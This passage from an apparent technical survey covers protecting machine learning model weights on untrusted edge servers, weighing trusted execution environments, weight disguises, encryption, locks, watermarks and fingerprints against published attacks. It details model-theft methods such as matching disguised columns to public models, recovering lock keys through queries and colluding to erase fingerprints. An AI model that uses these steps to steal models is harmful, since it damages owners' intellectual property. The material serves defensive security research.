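A lease of several days with a saved key is reasonable for the server in clinic B's locked room, where a storm is probably a greater risk than theft. Clinic A, whose server is in an unstaffed telephone exchange, should prefer a lease of a few hours with no saved key, and accept that doctors will sometimes have to read scans without the classifier. A lease of any length restricts only programs that follow it. An operator who has already extracted the data key can decrypt a saved copy of the model and run it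 on another computer indefinitely.

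## Running a model the operator cannot read

Once a server has the data key, it must decrypt clinic A's classifier to run it, because ordinary software cannot compute with encrypted weights. A TEE hides the decrypted weights from the operator, but it may be too small or too slow for the whole model.

*GuaranTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) reports that TrustZone, the most widely used TEE on edge devices, typically offers 16 to 64 MB of protected memory. Clinic A's 58 MB model would fit only at the top of that range, with little room for intermediate results. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) puts the protected memory on microcontrollers at tens of kilobytes.

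Edge servers with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP have enough protected memory for the classifier, but they run it slowly because a CPU is much slower than a GPU at the multiplications that make up most of a neural network. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023) reports that running a whole model in a TEE can be up to 50 times slower. A GPU with a confidential mode avoids this slowdown but is expensive. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) gives a price of about $30,000 for an NVIDIA H100 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a fast gaming GPU without that mode.

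Many researchers have therefore tried partitioned execution, which runs part of the model inside the TEE and the rest on ordinary hardware. Most of these designs have turned out to leak nearly the whole model.

### Keeping the whole model inside

GuaranTEE runs the complete model in a realm, a protected virtual machine in Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture. A realm can use as much memory as the device has. The owner checks the realm's attestation report before sending the model, and the device's other software can then read only the inputs and the answers. The model is unchanged, so it loses no accuracy, and an attacker who cannot break the realm's protection can copy the model only through queries.

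An image-recognition model needed about 1.7 times as many instructions in a realm as in an ordinary virtual machine. Siby and colleagues measured this in Arm's simulator because no processor with the new architecture was available at the time. The figure is a ratio of instruction counts, so the slowdown in seconds could be different.

VECODI protects whole models on microcontrollers, whose TEEs cannot hold one. A small trusted program in the TEE closes off a region of ordinary memory, where the model runs while the device's other software is locked out. The code that runs the model stays outside the TEE, so a bug in it cannot expose the keys stored there. This reduced trusted code by 95.64 per cent compared with earlier designs. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to each run, which implies a run took about 1.2 seconds.

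VECODI also lets the owner limit how many times the model runs, which slows down anyone trying to copy it through its answers. Each run needs an authorisation that traces back to the owner. Kiri and colleagues built the system for single-core microcontrollers, but clinic A could also limit runs on an edge server by having the protected program stop after an agreed number of scans.

Some chips have a built-in accelerator for neural networks. *ASGARD* extends the TEE on existing Arm chips to cover that accelerator and reports almost no slowdown. A server's GPU is usually a separate card with its own memory, so this method would not protect it.

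Zhang and colleagues measured how much full protection slows image classification on a desktop computer with Intel SGX. ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, processed 7.67 images a second inside the TEE and 289 on an unprotected GPU. VGG16, a much larger network, processed 1.55 images a second in the TEE and 103 on the GPU.

### Hiding only the last layers

A neural network computes in layers, each passing its results to the next. The first layers of an image classifier respond to general features such as colours, while the last layers are specific to the task and retain more information about individual training images. In *DarkneTZ* (2020), Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore put the last layers in TrustZone and left the others in ordinary memory.

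Hiding just the output layer slowed the model by 3 per cent and made membership inference no better than guessing. Filling all the protected memory with layers slowed it by up to 10 per cent. The model's accuracy did not change. But these attacks tried to identify training images, and blocking them does not stop a thief from using the exposed layers to rebuild the model.

### Sending the multiplications to a GPU

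In Slalom, an earlier design, the TEE sends the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU and does the remaining steps itself. To hide an input h, the TEE adds a random mask r and sends h + r. The GPU multiplies this by the weights W and returns (h + r)W. The TEE then subtracts rW, which it calculated in advance, to get hW.

A dishonest GPU could return a wrong result, so the TEE checks it with a method called Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose h is (1, 2) and the rows of W are (1, 3) and (2, 1). The correct result is (5, 5). Before the run, the TEE picked a secret vector s = (2, 7) and calculated Ws = (23, 11). It now computes two short sums:

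(5, 5) · (2, 7) = 10 + 35 = 45

(1, 2) · (23, 11) = 23 + 22 = 45.

The two sums agree, so the TEE accepts the result. If the GPU had returned (5, 6), the first sum would have been 52. For a matrix with a thousand rows and columns, the check takes about 2,000 multiplications, compared with a million for the full calculation.

Oesch and colleagues point out that with Slalom, the GPU still has access to the weights. Slalom would hide clinic B's scans from the operator and detect false results, but the operator could copy clinic A's classifier from the GPU's memory.

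ShadowNet tries to protect the weights by disguising them before they leave the trusted execution environment (TEE). It multiplies each filter (a group of weights that detects one pattern) by a secret number, shuffles the filters and adds masks. The GPU computes with the disguised filters, and the TEE reverses the changes in the results. The model's answers stay the same, but the disguised weights keep much of their original structure, which an attacker can use to undo the disguise.

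### Filling in the hidden layers

Designs that hide some layers or disguise the weights give less protection when the model was adapted from a public one, and few organisations train a model from scratch. Clinic A probably started from a public image model and trained it further on its own scans, which changed most of the weights only slightly. An operator who knows the public model therefore already has an approximate copy of whatever the TEE hides.

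In the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, the thief first identifies the public model, which is often possible from the exposed layers. The thief then copies those layers and fills the gaps with the corresponding layers of the public model. Finally, the thief queries the protected classifier and trains the combined model on the answers. The number of queries was less than 1 per cent of the size of the original training set.

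The researchers tried this on five published designs, using three networks and four image sets. For comparison, they also attacked a model that ran entirely inside the TEE and returned only a label. The table shows how accurate the stolen copies of ResNet-18 were on photographs from ten classes. The last column gives the average accuracy across all twelve combinations of network and image set, as a multiple of the accuracy of copies stolen from the fully enclosed model.

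| What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the copy | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Largest 1 per cent of weights (Magnitude) | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| A random fifth of the layers (SOTER) | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| Non-linear steps, with the other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| Separately trained private parts (TEESlice) | 31.4% | 1.23 |
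| The whole model | 19.9% | 1.00 |

ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection. Attackers recovered 95 per cent of its disguised weights by comparing them with the public model.

Hiding more layers protects the model better, but it soon puts most of the computation inside the TEE, which partial hiding is meant to avoid. To protect a model as well as full enclosure does, the four designs that hide layers or individual weights needed between 82 and 95 per cent of the computation inside the TEE on average. The amount also varied unpredictably. When hiding the last layers of a network called AlexNet, 39 per cent of the computation was enough with one set of images, but 100 per cent was needed with another. An owner could find the right amount only by attacking the model at many settings.

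The low figure for full enclosure depends on the small number of queries and on the model returning only labels. Clinic B could make a much better copy by sending more of its archived scans. At best, partitioning leaves the operator in the same position as anyone else who can query the model.

### Separating public and private parts before training

Zhang and colleagues concluded that designers had been partitioning models too late, after training. Training on private data changes every layer, so any layer left outside the TEE leaks some information. Their design, TEESlice, partitions the model before this training and trains only the part that will stay inside the TEE.

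Clinic A would take a public image model, freeze its weights, and add small "slices", each of which takes the output of one public layer and feeds into a later one. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the corresponding public layer. The clinic trains only the slices on its scans and repeatedly removes the least important ones until accuracy falls too far. The slices and the public model's non-linear steps run in the TEE. The GPU does the public model's multiplications and never holds a weight that clinic A trained.

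The TEE masks everything it sends to the GPU, as in Slalom. Without the masks, the operator could record each slice's inputs and outputs and use them to train an imitation of that slice.

On average, about 5 per cent of the computation ran in the TEE. ResNet-18 processed 47 to 65 images a second, depending on the dataset, which is six to eight times faster than running the whole model in the TEE but still at least four times slower than an unprotected GPU. Accuracy usually changed little, and the average relative loss was 0.34 per cent excluding AlexNet. In the worst case, ResNet-18's accuracy on a 100-class image dataset fell from 79.9 to 76.8 per cent.

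The paper describes TEESlice as equal to full enclosure, though in eight of the twelve tests the copies stolen from TEESlice were somewhat more accurate than those stolen under full enclosure. In one test they were right 30.9 per cent of the time instead of 14.6. These copies would still be useless to a thief, and the difference is tiny compared with the failures of the older designs.

GNNVault trains graph neural networks in the same order. It first trains a public part without the private connections between data points, then a small private part that corrects the public one. The private part and the connections stay in the TEE. This suits a shop that wants to hide who bought what, but an image classifier has no such graph to protect.

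### Masks must not repeat

A TEE that masks its data needs a new random mask r for every run, along with the product rW, computed in advance. Computing rW inside the TEE takes as much work as the multiplication it is meant to avoid. Some designs save time by preparing a small set of masks at startup and mixing them in new proportions for each run.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that building masks from a small precomputed set breaks the protection. If a system prepares ten masks, every later mask is a combination of those ten, although the data it should hide may consist of thousands of numbers. An attacker who collects enough masked data can work out which combinations are possible and remove their effect. The researchers used this method to recover the secret order of the weights in one layer of LLaMA-3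 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, in about six minutes and without a public base model.

The same shortcut also defeats some integrity checks. To catch a GPU that returns false results, SOTER mixes the real data with test inputs whose correct answers are known. It makes these tests by combining ten prepared inputs, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify the other results.

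TEESlice lets the owner calculate rW ahead of time, which is safe if the TEE uses each mask once. A vault would have to produce a steady supply of masks, for example overnight when nobody is sending scans. If the supply runs out, the server should make clinic B wait rather than reuse a mask.

### Disguised weights in language models

Language models are too large for most TEEs, so researchers have worked especially hard to disguise their weights. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues showed that the popular disguises share a flaw. Each column of a weight matrix is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. The disguises shuffle the columns and change their lengths, but not their directions.

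Suppose a column of the public model is (3, 4), and private training changes it to (3.1, 4.1). The disguise multiplies the column by 5 and moves it to another position in the matrix. The attacker finds the column (15.5, 20.5) and divides its first number by its second. The ratio is 0.756, close to the public column's 0.75, so the disguised column probably came from that public column. Real columns have hundreds of numbers or more, which makes accidental matches very unlikely.

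The attack, called ArrowMatch, matched more than 99.9 per cent of the columns correctly. It then estimated their lengths by training on a few answers from the protected model. In one test, the original model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91.9 per cent accuracy. Copies stolen from models protected by five disguises scored between 90.4 and 91.7 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent when the whole model was in the TEE.

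Wang and colleagues proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. Before shuffling, it replaces each column w with

pw + qv,

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and v is a secret vector that all the columns in the matrix share. The TEE needs only one small extra multiplication per matrix to remove v from the results. ArrowMatch then produced copies only about 10 per cent more accurate than those stolen from a fully enclosed model.

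The table gives the time in milliseconds for one input on a desktop computer with SGX. ViT-Base is an image model, and GPT2-XL is a language model with about 1.5 billion weights.

| Design | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
| ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
| Slalom, weights visible | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

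ArrowCloak was 2.4 to 3.6 times faster than full enclosure. Even Slalom, which does not hide the weights, was at most 5.4 times faster, because the TEE still does some of the computation and data must move in and out of it.

About a year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke this repair in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Their attack relies on every column of the disguised matrix containing a multiple of the same vector v. Since v is a sum of many columns, it is long and dominates the matrix. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which the columns differ most, which was within 0.032 degrees of v in every layer they measured. The attacker removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns, then matches what remains.

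This attack needs no queries. It matched at least 99.92 per cent of the columns in six tests, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals for 94.4 to 99.5 per cent of inputs. Liu and colleagues also reject ArrowCloak's mathematical security argument, which compared breaking the disguise to solving a well-known hard problem in cryptography. ArrowCloak's designers wrote the disguise in a form similar to that problem, but they did not show that anyone who can break the disguise can also solve the problem, which a security proof would require.

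Using more shared vectors weakens the attack but increases the TEE's work. With 64 vectors, the stolen film-review model still agreed with the original 95.5 per cent of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48.1 per cent, which is no better than chance. But removing r shared vectors from the result of multiplying by an n-by-n matrix takes about 2r/n times as much work as the multiplication itself. For this model n is 768, so using 512 vectors requires about a third more work than doing the whole multiplication in the TEE.

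*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma behind all these designs. A completely random mask over every weight would be secure, but removing its effect would take the TEE as long as running the layer. A useful mask therefore has to be simple, and attackers can exploit that simplicity.

Researchers found that many published methods of disguising model weights use four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a few scattered weights, and adding a mask built from a few shared vectors. One attack, Collapse, works against combinations of all four. It records several disguised versions of the same weights while the trusted execution environment (TEE) changes its secrets, so frequent changes give the attacker more versions to compare.

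Collapse also defeats LoRO, which Xiong and colleagues (2025) presented as both fast and secure. *LoRO* reported that a protected language model took 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected one, compared with 112 times for a model enclosed in a TEE. The method is fast, but it protects a model only if attackers don't know how to find the mask.

Zhou and colleagues add two operations that mix columns with one another and alter rows and columns together. On average, these made Collapse no more effective than an attack on a fully enclosed model. Zhou and colleagues tested the repair only against the existing form of Collapse and say they do not claim it is secure in general. Given how ArrowCloak fared, clinic A should wait to use the repair until other researchers have tried to break it.

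### MirageNet and its decoys

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) disguises image classifiers by subtracting a secret combination of random filters from each real filter, adding decoys and shuffling them all. The GPU runs all the filters, including the random ones and the decoys, and the TEE uses secret coefficients to combine the outputs into the correct result. The paper reports that accuracy is unchanged and that stolen copies perform no better than guessing. It also reports 16 per cent less overhead than similar designs, but the abstract still has a drafting note beside that number to insert the actual value.

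The faster version of the design has a weakness because it saves work by subtracting the same combination c from every filter in a layer. The GPU therefore receives w₁ − c and w₂ − c, and subtracting one from the other cancels c and leaves w₁ − w₂. An attacker would still have to undo the shuffling and recognise the decoys, but comparisons with a public model could help with both. The paper tests earlier attacks that compare directions, but not the attacks on shared masks, which appeared only in August and September 2026. Until someone tries those attacks on MirageNet, its results are little evidence of whether it would protect clinic A.

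### Computing on encrypted data

Two cryptographic methods avoid the need for a TEE. One, homomorphic encryption, lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers to get an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. Other operations have to be approximated with polynomials, which takes many extra steps.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that THOR, an earlier system, took 1,651.9 seconds to pass a 128-token input through Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU. Their own system was 4.51 times faster, taking about six minutes. A language model normally produces one token per pass, so an answer of a few sentences would take far longer. *Cachemir* (2026) reuses intermediate results from earlier tokens to shorten this time.

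Adding GPUs does not always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight gaming GPUs than on four because the connections between them were too slow. *TurboFHE* divides the work according to the hardware.

These systems encrypt the user's input, while the server holds the model's weights in readable form. They would protect clinic B's scans from the operator but leave clinic A's classifier exposed. Clinic A could encrypt the weights as well, but then each multiplication takes more computation. If clinic B holds the decryption key, B and the operator could decrypt the weights together. If clinic A keeps the key, A has to decrypt every answer, so the classifier stops working whenever the connection to A fails.

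Multi-party computation suits the weights better. Clinic A splits each weight into random shares and gives them to servers run by different companies. Modulo 17, a weight of 7 could become 10 and 14, which add up to 24, or 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, one server calculates 10 × 3 = 30, or 13, and the other calculates 14 × 3 = 42, or 8. These results add up to 21, or 4, which is also 7 × 3 modulo 17. Neither server learns the weight unless they share their numbers.

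If the input is secret too, or the calculation goes beyond simple sums, the servers have to exchange many messages. *FESC* (2026) cites PUMA, a system described in its paper's title as running LLaMA-7B securely "in five minutes". That is similar to the homomorphic timing and far too slow for conversation. The method also needs at least two operators who will not collude against clinic A, and a fast connection between their servers.

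Small image classifiers are a more realistic use. Passing 128 tokens through an 8-billion-weight model takes about a trillion multiplications, whereas ResNet-18 needs roughly 2 billion for an ordinary-sized photograph. If the homomorphic system's running time fell in proportion, it would take less than a second, but the steps between the multiplications probably would not shrink as much. A safer guess is several seconds to a few minutes, which a hospital could accept for non-urgent scans. For models with billions of weights, cryptographic methods are usable only for occasional short tasks that can wait.

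The H100 that needed six minutes for the encrypted input could run the same model at close to normal speed in its confidential mode. Homomorphic encryption is therefore worth the delay mainly for people who do not trust the hardware's protection.

### Choosing a design by model size

Clinic A should run its whole classifier inside a protected virtual machine on the server's processor. A classifier of similar size processed 7.67 images a second in an older TEE on a desktop computer, or more than 600,000 a day. Even if a large medical scan took a hundred times as long as a test image, the server could process more than 6,000 a day. The clinic would not need to retrain the model or buy a special GPU, and the operator could not read the weights without breaking the TEE.

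If the edge machine has only TrustZone, clinic A could store each weight in two bytes instead of four, which reduces the file to 29 MB and leaves some room for intermediate results in a 64 MB TEE. The clinic would have to check that the smaller weights did not reduce accuracy. If the TEE has less memory, the best partitioned design is to retrain the classifier as a TEESlice model.

A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Its owner should use a GPU with a confidential mode and keep the whole model inside the protected hardware. Running it on the processor alone is possible for work that can wait, such as a hospital summarising patient records overnight. GPT2-XL took 23 seconds per input on the desktop computer, so a model five times larger might take about two minutes there, and less on a modern server.

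Without a confidential GPU, the owner of a language model can also separate the private weights from the public ones before training. Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, running the public base on an ordinary GPU and the adapters in the TEE. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *AegisGuard* that data then passes between the GPU and the TEE so often that communication becomes the main delay. They move the less sensitive adapters to the GPU, which is faster but again puts privately trained weights where the operator can read them. An owner who chooses this option should test it against an attacker who has the public base model.

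A company that trained its language model from scratch has no public part to put on the GPU. If the edge server has no confidential GPU and its processor is too slow, the company should keep the model on its own hardware and answer queries from there. If it instead put disguised weights on the edge server, the operator could save them and might later break the disguise.

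## Locks, watermarks and fingerprints in the weights

Encryption and TEEs protect a model until someone obtains the decryption key or gets past the hardware, after which the thief has an unprotected copy. Clinic A can prepare for this by changing the model's weights. A locked model gives useful answers only with a secret key, a watermark shows who owns the model, and a fingerprint shows which requester received that copy.

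Oesch and colleagues distinguish three things an attacker may achieve against a locked model: copying the locked file, recovering weights that work without the lock, and querying the device where the model works. A lock may make the copied file useless without preventing the other two. No lock stops clinic B from sending scans to a working server and training an imitation on the answers.

### A key that flips neurons

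A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, then applies ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) presented a lock called HPNN, which gives each protected neuron one key bit and flips the sign of the neuron's total before ReLU if that bit is 1. The owner chooses the key before training, so the weights adapt to these flips. The owner can then publish the weights, because the key is stored inside a trusted chip.

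Accuracy without the key fell by 73.22 to 80.17 per cent across the networks and datasets that Chakraborty and colleagues tested. They also reported that the lock resisted fine-tuning by a thief.

Querying a working device is a more serious threat to a locked model than fine-tuning. Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered the key this way in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose a neuron's total is 2x − 6, and a key bit of 1 flips its sign. The total is zero at x = 3 either way, so a thief can find that point from the published weights. If the bit is 0, raising x to 3.1 makes the neuron output 0.2, and lowering it to 2.9 leaves the output at zero. If the bit is 1, the reverse happens. The thief tries both values and sees which one changes the device's answer.

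The attack goes through the network layer by layer, because the zero points in each layer depend only on the key bits before it. When no change to the input affects one neuron alone, the thief treats the missing bits as adjustable numbers between −1 and 1 and trains them until the copy's outputs match the device's. To catch mistakes, the thief checks whether the slope of the device's output changes where the next layer's zero points should be, and flips the least certain bits if it doesn't.

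This recovered every key bit in all twelve tests. The table shows the longest key for each network. The first two networks classify handwritten digits, and the others classify small photographs.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the right key | Average accuracy with wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
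| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

On the two larger networks, a thief could skip the attack and use any random key. The much larger drops in the original paper may come from locking more of the neurons, which would also make the key longer and the attack slower.

The attack needs the scores behind each answer. Clinic A could make it harder by returning only the diagnosis and limiting the number of scans. At 100 scans a day, the attack's 122,744 queries would take more than three years. But Clinic A would need a TEE on the operator's server to protect the program that enforces these restrictions, and it could keep the whole model inside the same TEE.

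### A password made of fixed neurons

*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes EdgePro, a lock that needs no special chip. The owner picks 5 per cent of the neurons in each layer at random and replaces each one's computed output with a fixed value between 0 and 1. The owner also multiplies each layer's outputs by a secret factor. The password consists of the chosen neurons, their fixed values and the factors.

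During training, the owner alternates between two halves of the data. The model learns correct labels on one half, with the password applied, and random wrong labels on the other, without it. This trains the model to be inaccurate when someone runs a copy without the password.

| Network and number of classes | Ordinary model | With password | Without password | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
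| ResNet-18, 10 | 87.28% | 87.10% | 11.71% | 18% |
| VGG-19, 100 | 73.77% | 70.52% | 1.00% | 113% |
| DenseNet-121, 200 | 55.47% | 55.10% | 0.35% | 34% |

Without the password, all three models do about as well as guessing. Across twelve networks, the lock reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average.

The researchers then let a thief fine-tune the stolen model on a tenth of the test images. On the sets with 100 and 200 classes, the thief's copy was only about a quarter as accurate as copies of models protected by other locks. Removing the least important neurons worked better against small models. On handwritten digits, it raised a thief's accuracy from 11.1 to as much as 62.3 per cent, but on ten classes of photographs the best result was 22.5 per cent.

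A thief can also search for the password. In a small digit classifier with one fixed neuron, and with the secret factors already known, the search took between 16 seconds and 28 minutes. With two fixed neurons, it took over 13 hours if the thief knew which layers they were in, and otherwise timed out. Fixing a different neuron sometimes restored nearly full accuracy, so the thief didn't always need to find the right one.

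It is easier for the operator of an edge server to read the password from memory, which is possible on ordinary hardware because the program has to apply the password every time it runs the model. Clinic B could also pass on the password with the file. EdgePro protects against somebody who steals only the disk, but ordinary encryption does that too, without retraining the model or slowing it down once it has loaded.

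### Reordered layers

A permutation lock leaves the weights' values unchanged but stores them in a secret order. Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, in which a positive score means disease. The hidden neurons have the weights (1, 1), (3, −1) and (0, 1). For a scan with the values (1, 2), they output 3, 1 and 2. The last layer has the weights (2, −5, 1), so the score is

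3 · 2 + 1 · (−5) + 2 · 1 = 3,

and the patient has the disease.

Clinic A locks the last layer by storing its weights as (−5, 1, 2). Someone who copies the file and runs it gets

3 · (−5) + 1 · 1 + 2 · 2 = −10,

which means healthy. A TEE that knows the order rearranges the neurons' outputs to (1, 2, 3) before the last layer. The score is then 1 · (−5) + 2 · 1 + 3 · 2 = 3, as before.

With three weights, there are only six orders to try. A layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B takes 4,096 numbers as input, and the number of ways to order them has about 13,000 digits.

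*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) locks every layer of a language model in this way, each with its own order. An ordinary GPU does the large multiplications. Between layers, the TEE masks the data as in Slalom, sends it to the GPU for one multiplication and puts the result into the next layer's order. The mask hides this order from an operator who compares the numbers before and after.

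With the key, accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. To test the lock, the researchers simulated a thief who copied the locked weights and fine-tuned them on 1 per cent of the training data. They compared this thief with one who knew only the architecture.

| Model and task | Original | Thief with the locked file | Thief with only the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 94.0% | 70.8% | 75.8% |
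| GPT-2, comparing sentences | 81.0% | 47.8% | 35.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, questions about a text | 68.3% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, medical questions | 71.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The film reviews have only two possible labels, so guessing already scores about 50 per cent. Across all twenty tests, the locked file barely helped the thief. A more careful thief, who kept most of the locked weights and retrained only the parts around the reordering, did slightly better, scoring 5.3 per cent on the mathematics problems with LLaMA2-7B. The original model scored 42.7 per cent on these problems, and the thief with only the architecture scored 1.0 per cent.

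The TEE performed less than 0.1 per cent of the arithmetic, but the researchers counted operations and didn't time the system on a device. The slowdown could be larger than 0.1 per cent, because data has to pass between the GPU and the TEE in every layer, which can take longer than the arithmetic. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) later reduced this traffic with a lock that uses the same order in all layers, and reported negligible overhead.

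TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard don't hide the weights' values, so a thief can use ArrowMatch to put the weights back in order if the owner started from a public model. Wang and colleagues list both among the designs that leave the weights' directions exposed. *TransLinkGuard* tested an attack in which the thief fine-tuned the locked weights, but not one in which the thief restored their order first.

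Clinic A probably started from a public image model, so it shouldn't rely on a permutation lock. A company that trained its model from scratch is less exposed to this attack, but its lock would still fail if someone found another way to recover the order.

A lock can also open only part of a model, and SECNEURON uses this to give different customers access to different parts. Because it uses real encryption, a thief can't recover the locked parts by sorting or fine-tuning them.

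### Tying the key to one machine

A lock doesn't keep the model at clinic B if the clinic can pass on its key. Some designs therefore derive the key from the hardware. When a memory chip powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and tiny manufacturing differences give every chip its own pattern. *RBNN* (2021) combines this pattern with a key for the user, so the user's key doesn't work on another device. The key doesn't require secure storage, which cheap devices often lack.

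*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes locks that tie a model to a single device, one product or a whole family of devices. Its "soft" locks only make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware. A lock for a product line would let clinic A replace a broken server without preparing a new copy, but a thief could also buy the same product and run a stolen copy on it.

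These locks are meant to stop someone who takes the file to another machine. The operator already has the right machine and can look for the restored weights in its memory. SCCH (2024), an Austrian software research centre that works on such locks, identified fine-tuning as a major threat to models that are only partly encrypted. A thief can start from the readable weights instead of training a model from scratch.

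### Proving where a model came from

A watermark can help a model's owner prove theft, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using the stolen model. Oesch and colleagues describe two kinds of watermark, one in the weights and one in the model's answers to secret inputs.

To put a watermark in the weights, clinic A picks groups of weights and a secret sign for each weight. It then trains the model so that the signed sum of each group is positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. If a group contains 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and the secret signs are plus, minus and plus, the sum is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1, which encodes a 1. Clinic A needs the suspect's model file to read the mark. A thief can shift or erase some bits by fine-tuning, and distillation produces new weights that never contained the mark.

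For a watermark in the answers, clinic A trains the classifier to give particular wrong diagnoses for, say, 20 secret images. It can then test a suspect's model by sending it those images over the internet. Suppose there are ten possible diagnoses and an independent model gives the chosen one a tenth of the time. The chance that it gives at least 10 of the 20 chosen answers is

Σ C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 10 to 20,

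or about 7 in a million. Clinic A can therefore still make its case if fine-tuning or pruning has erased half of the answers. This calculation fails if other models tend to make the same mistakes, so the clinic should first try the images on models that it knows to be independent.

A watermark has a harder time surviving distillation, because the thief's new model learns the secret answers only if the thief happens to query the original with images similar to the secret ones. Ordinary scans may never trigger those answers.

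A thief can also try to claim ownership by searching the stolen model for images that produce odd answers and presenting them as a watermark. To guard against this, clinic A should publish a signed, dated hash of its secret images before it releases the model. It can later reveal the images and show that they match the hash.

### A separate fingerprint for each requester

If clinic A puts the same watermark in every copy of its model, a leaked copy shows that the model came from A but not who leaked it. A therefore needs a different mark in each copy. When a copy turns up on another server, A checks the mark against its list of issued marks to find which clinic received that copy.

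Suppose each clinic's fingerprint is a random string of 64 bits. The copy may have lost some bits to fine-tuning, so A accuses a clinic if at least 52 match. About half of an innocent clinic's bits match by chance. The chance that 52 or more match is about 1 in 4 million, and the chance that A accuses any of 100 innocent clinics is about 1 in 44,000. If A lowered the threshold to 40, it could recognise copies that had lost more bits, but it would probably accuse two or three innocent clinics as well.

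Fingerprints conflict with key wrapping, because clinics that share one encrypted file all decrypt the same copy. To give each requester a different fingerprint, Clinic A has to encrypt and upload a separate version for each one. For 100 clinics that takes a manageable 5.8 GB. For a 140 GB language model it would take 14 TB, so the owner would do better to store the common weights once and put the fingerprint in a small part encrypted separately for each requester. That part must be hard to replace, because a thief who replaces it also removes the fingerprint.

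A fingerprint shows which copy of a model leaked, but not who leaked it. If B's copy leaks, the source may be B's staff, an intruder, or a company that runs B's server. It may also be clinic A, which made the copy and could have kept a duplicate. A would therefore want access records or other evidence as well before relying on a fingerprint in court.

Some systems use a mark to control what a device may run. Chen, Fu and colleagues developed DeepAttest, which puts a device-specific fingerprint in the model and has a TEE check it before the model runs. *AttestLLM* (2025) applies a similar check to language models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families. It puts the signature in the values that pass between the models' layers. Such checks can stop an operator from quietly substituting another model on protected hardware, but they don't stop a thief from running a stolen copy on a computer without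 the check.

### Requesters who compare their copies

Two clinics can attack their fingerprints together. They compare their files, find the groups of weights that differ, and build a new copy that takes each of those groups from either file at random. Half of the bits are the same in both fingerprints, and half of the rest match each clinic's fingerprint by chance. The new copy therefore matches each fingerprint in about 48 of 64 bits, which is below the threshold of 52, so neither clinic will usually be identified.

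A longer fingerprint solves this. With 640 bits, each of the two clinics would match on about 480 of them. If Clinic A set the threshold at 400, it would almost certainly catch both, and the chance of accusing a particular innocent clinic would be less than one in a billion.

The length has to grow quickly with the number of clinics involved. If c clinics mix their copies in this way, each matches in a fraction

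1/2 + 1/(2c)

of the bits. For ten clinics this is 55 per cent, compared with 50 for an innocent one. Random variation in the fraction shrinks only with the square root of the fingerprint's length, so five times as many colluders require 25 times as many bits, or 16,000 instead of 640. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published codes whose length also grows with the square of the number of colluders, but which work however the colluders combine their copies.

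Tardos assumes that colluders can't change the places where their copies agree. This is reasonable for films, where the pirates don't know which details carry the mark, but less so for models. The clinics could fine-tune every weight of the mixed copy, or use it to train a new model. A classifier with 15 million weights may have room for 16,000 bits, but clinic A would have to test how many survive fine-tuning or retraining and how much the marks reduce accuracy.

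### Different models on different servers

Oesch and colleagues describe several ways to give each device its own model, so that an altered scan that fools one stolen copy may not fool the rest. The owner can vary the random starting weights, the fine-tuning data or the architecture, or give each device a different subset of a group of models.

Models with different weights can still make the same mistakes. Researchers have trained groups of models to differ more, for instance in which changes to an image affect them most. But they designed these methods for groups that answer together, so that one model can correct another. It is still unclear whether the methods help when each hospital has only one model from the group.

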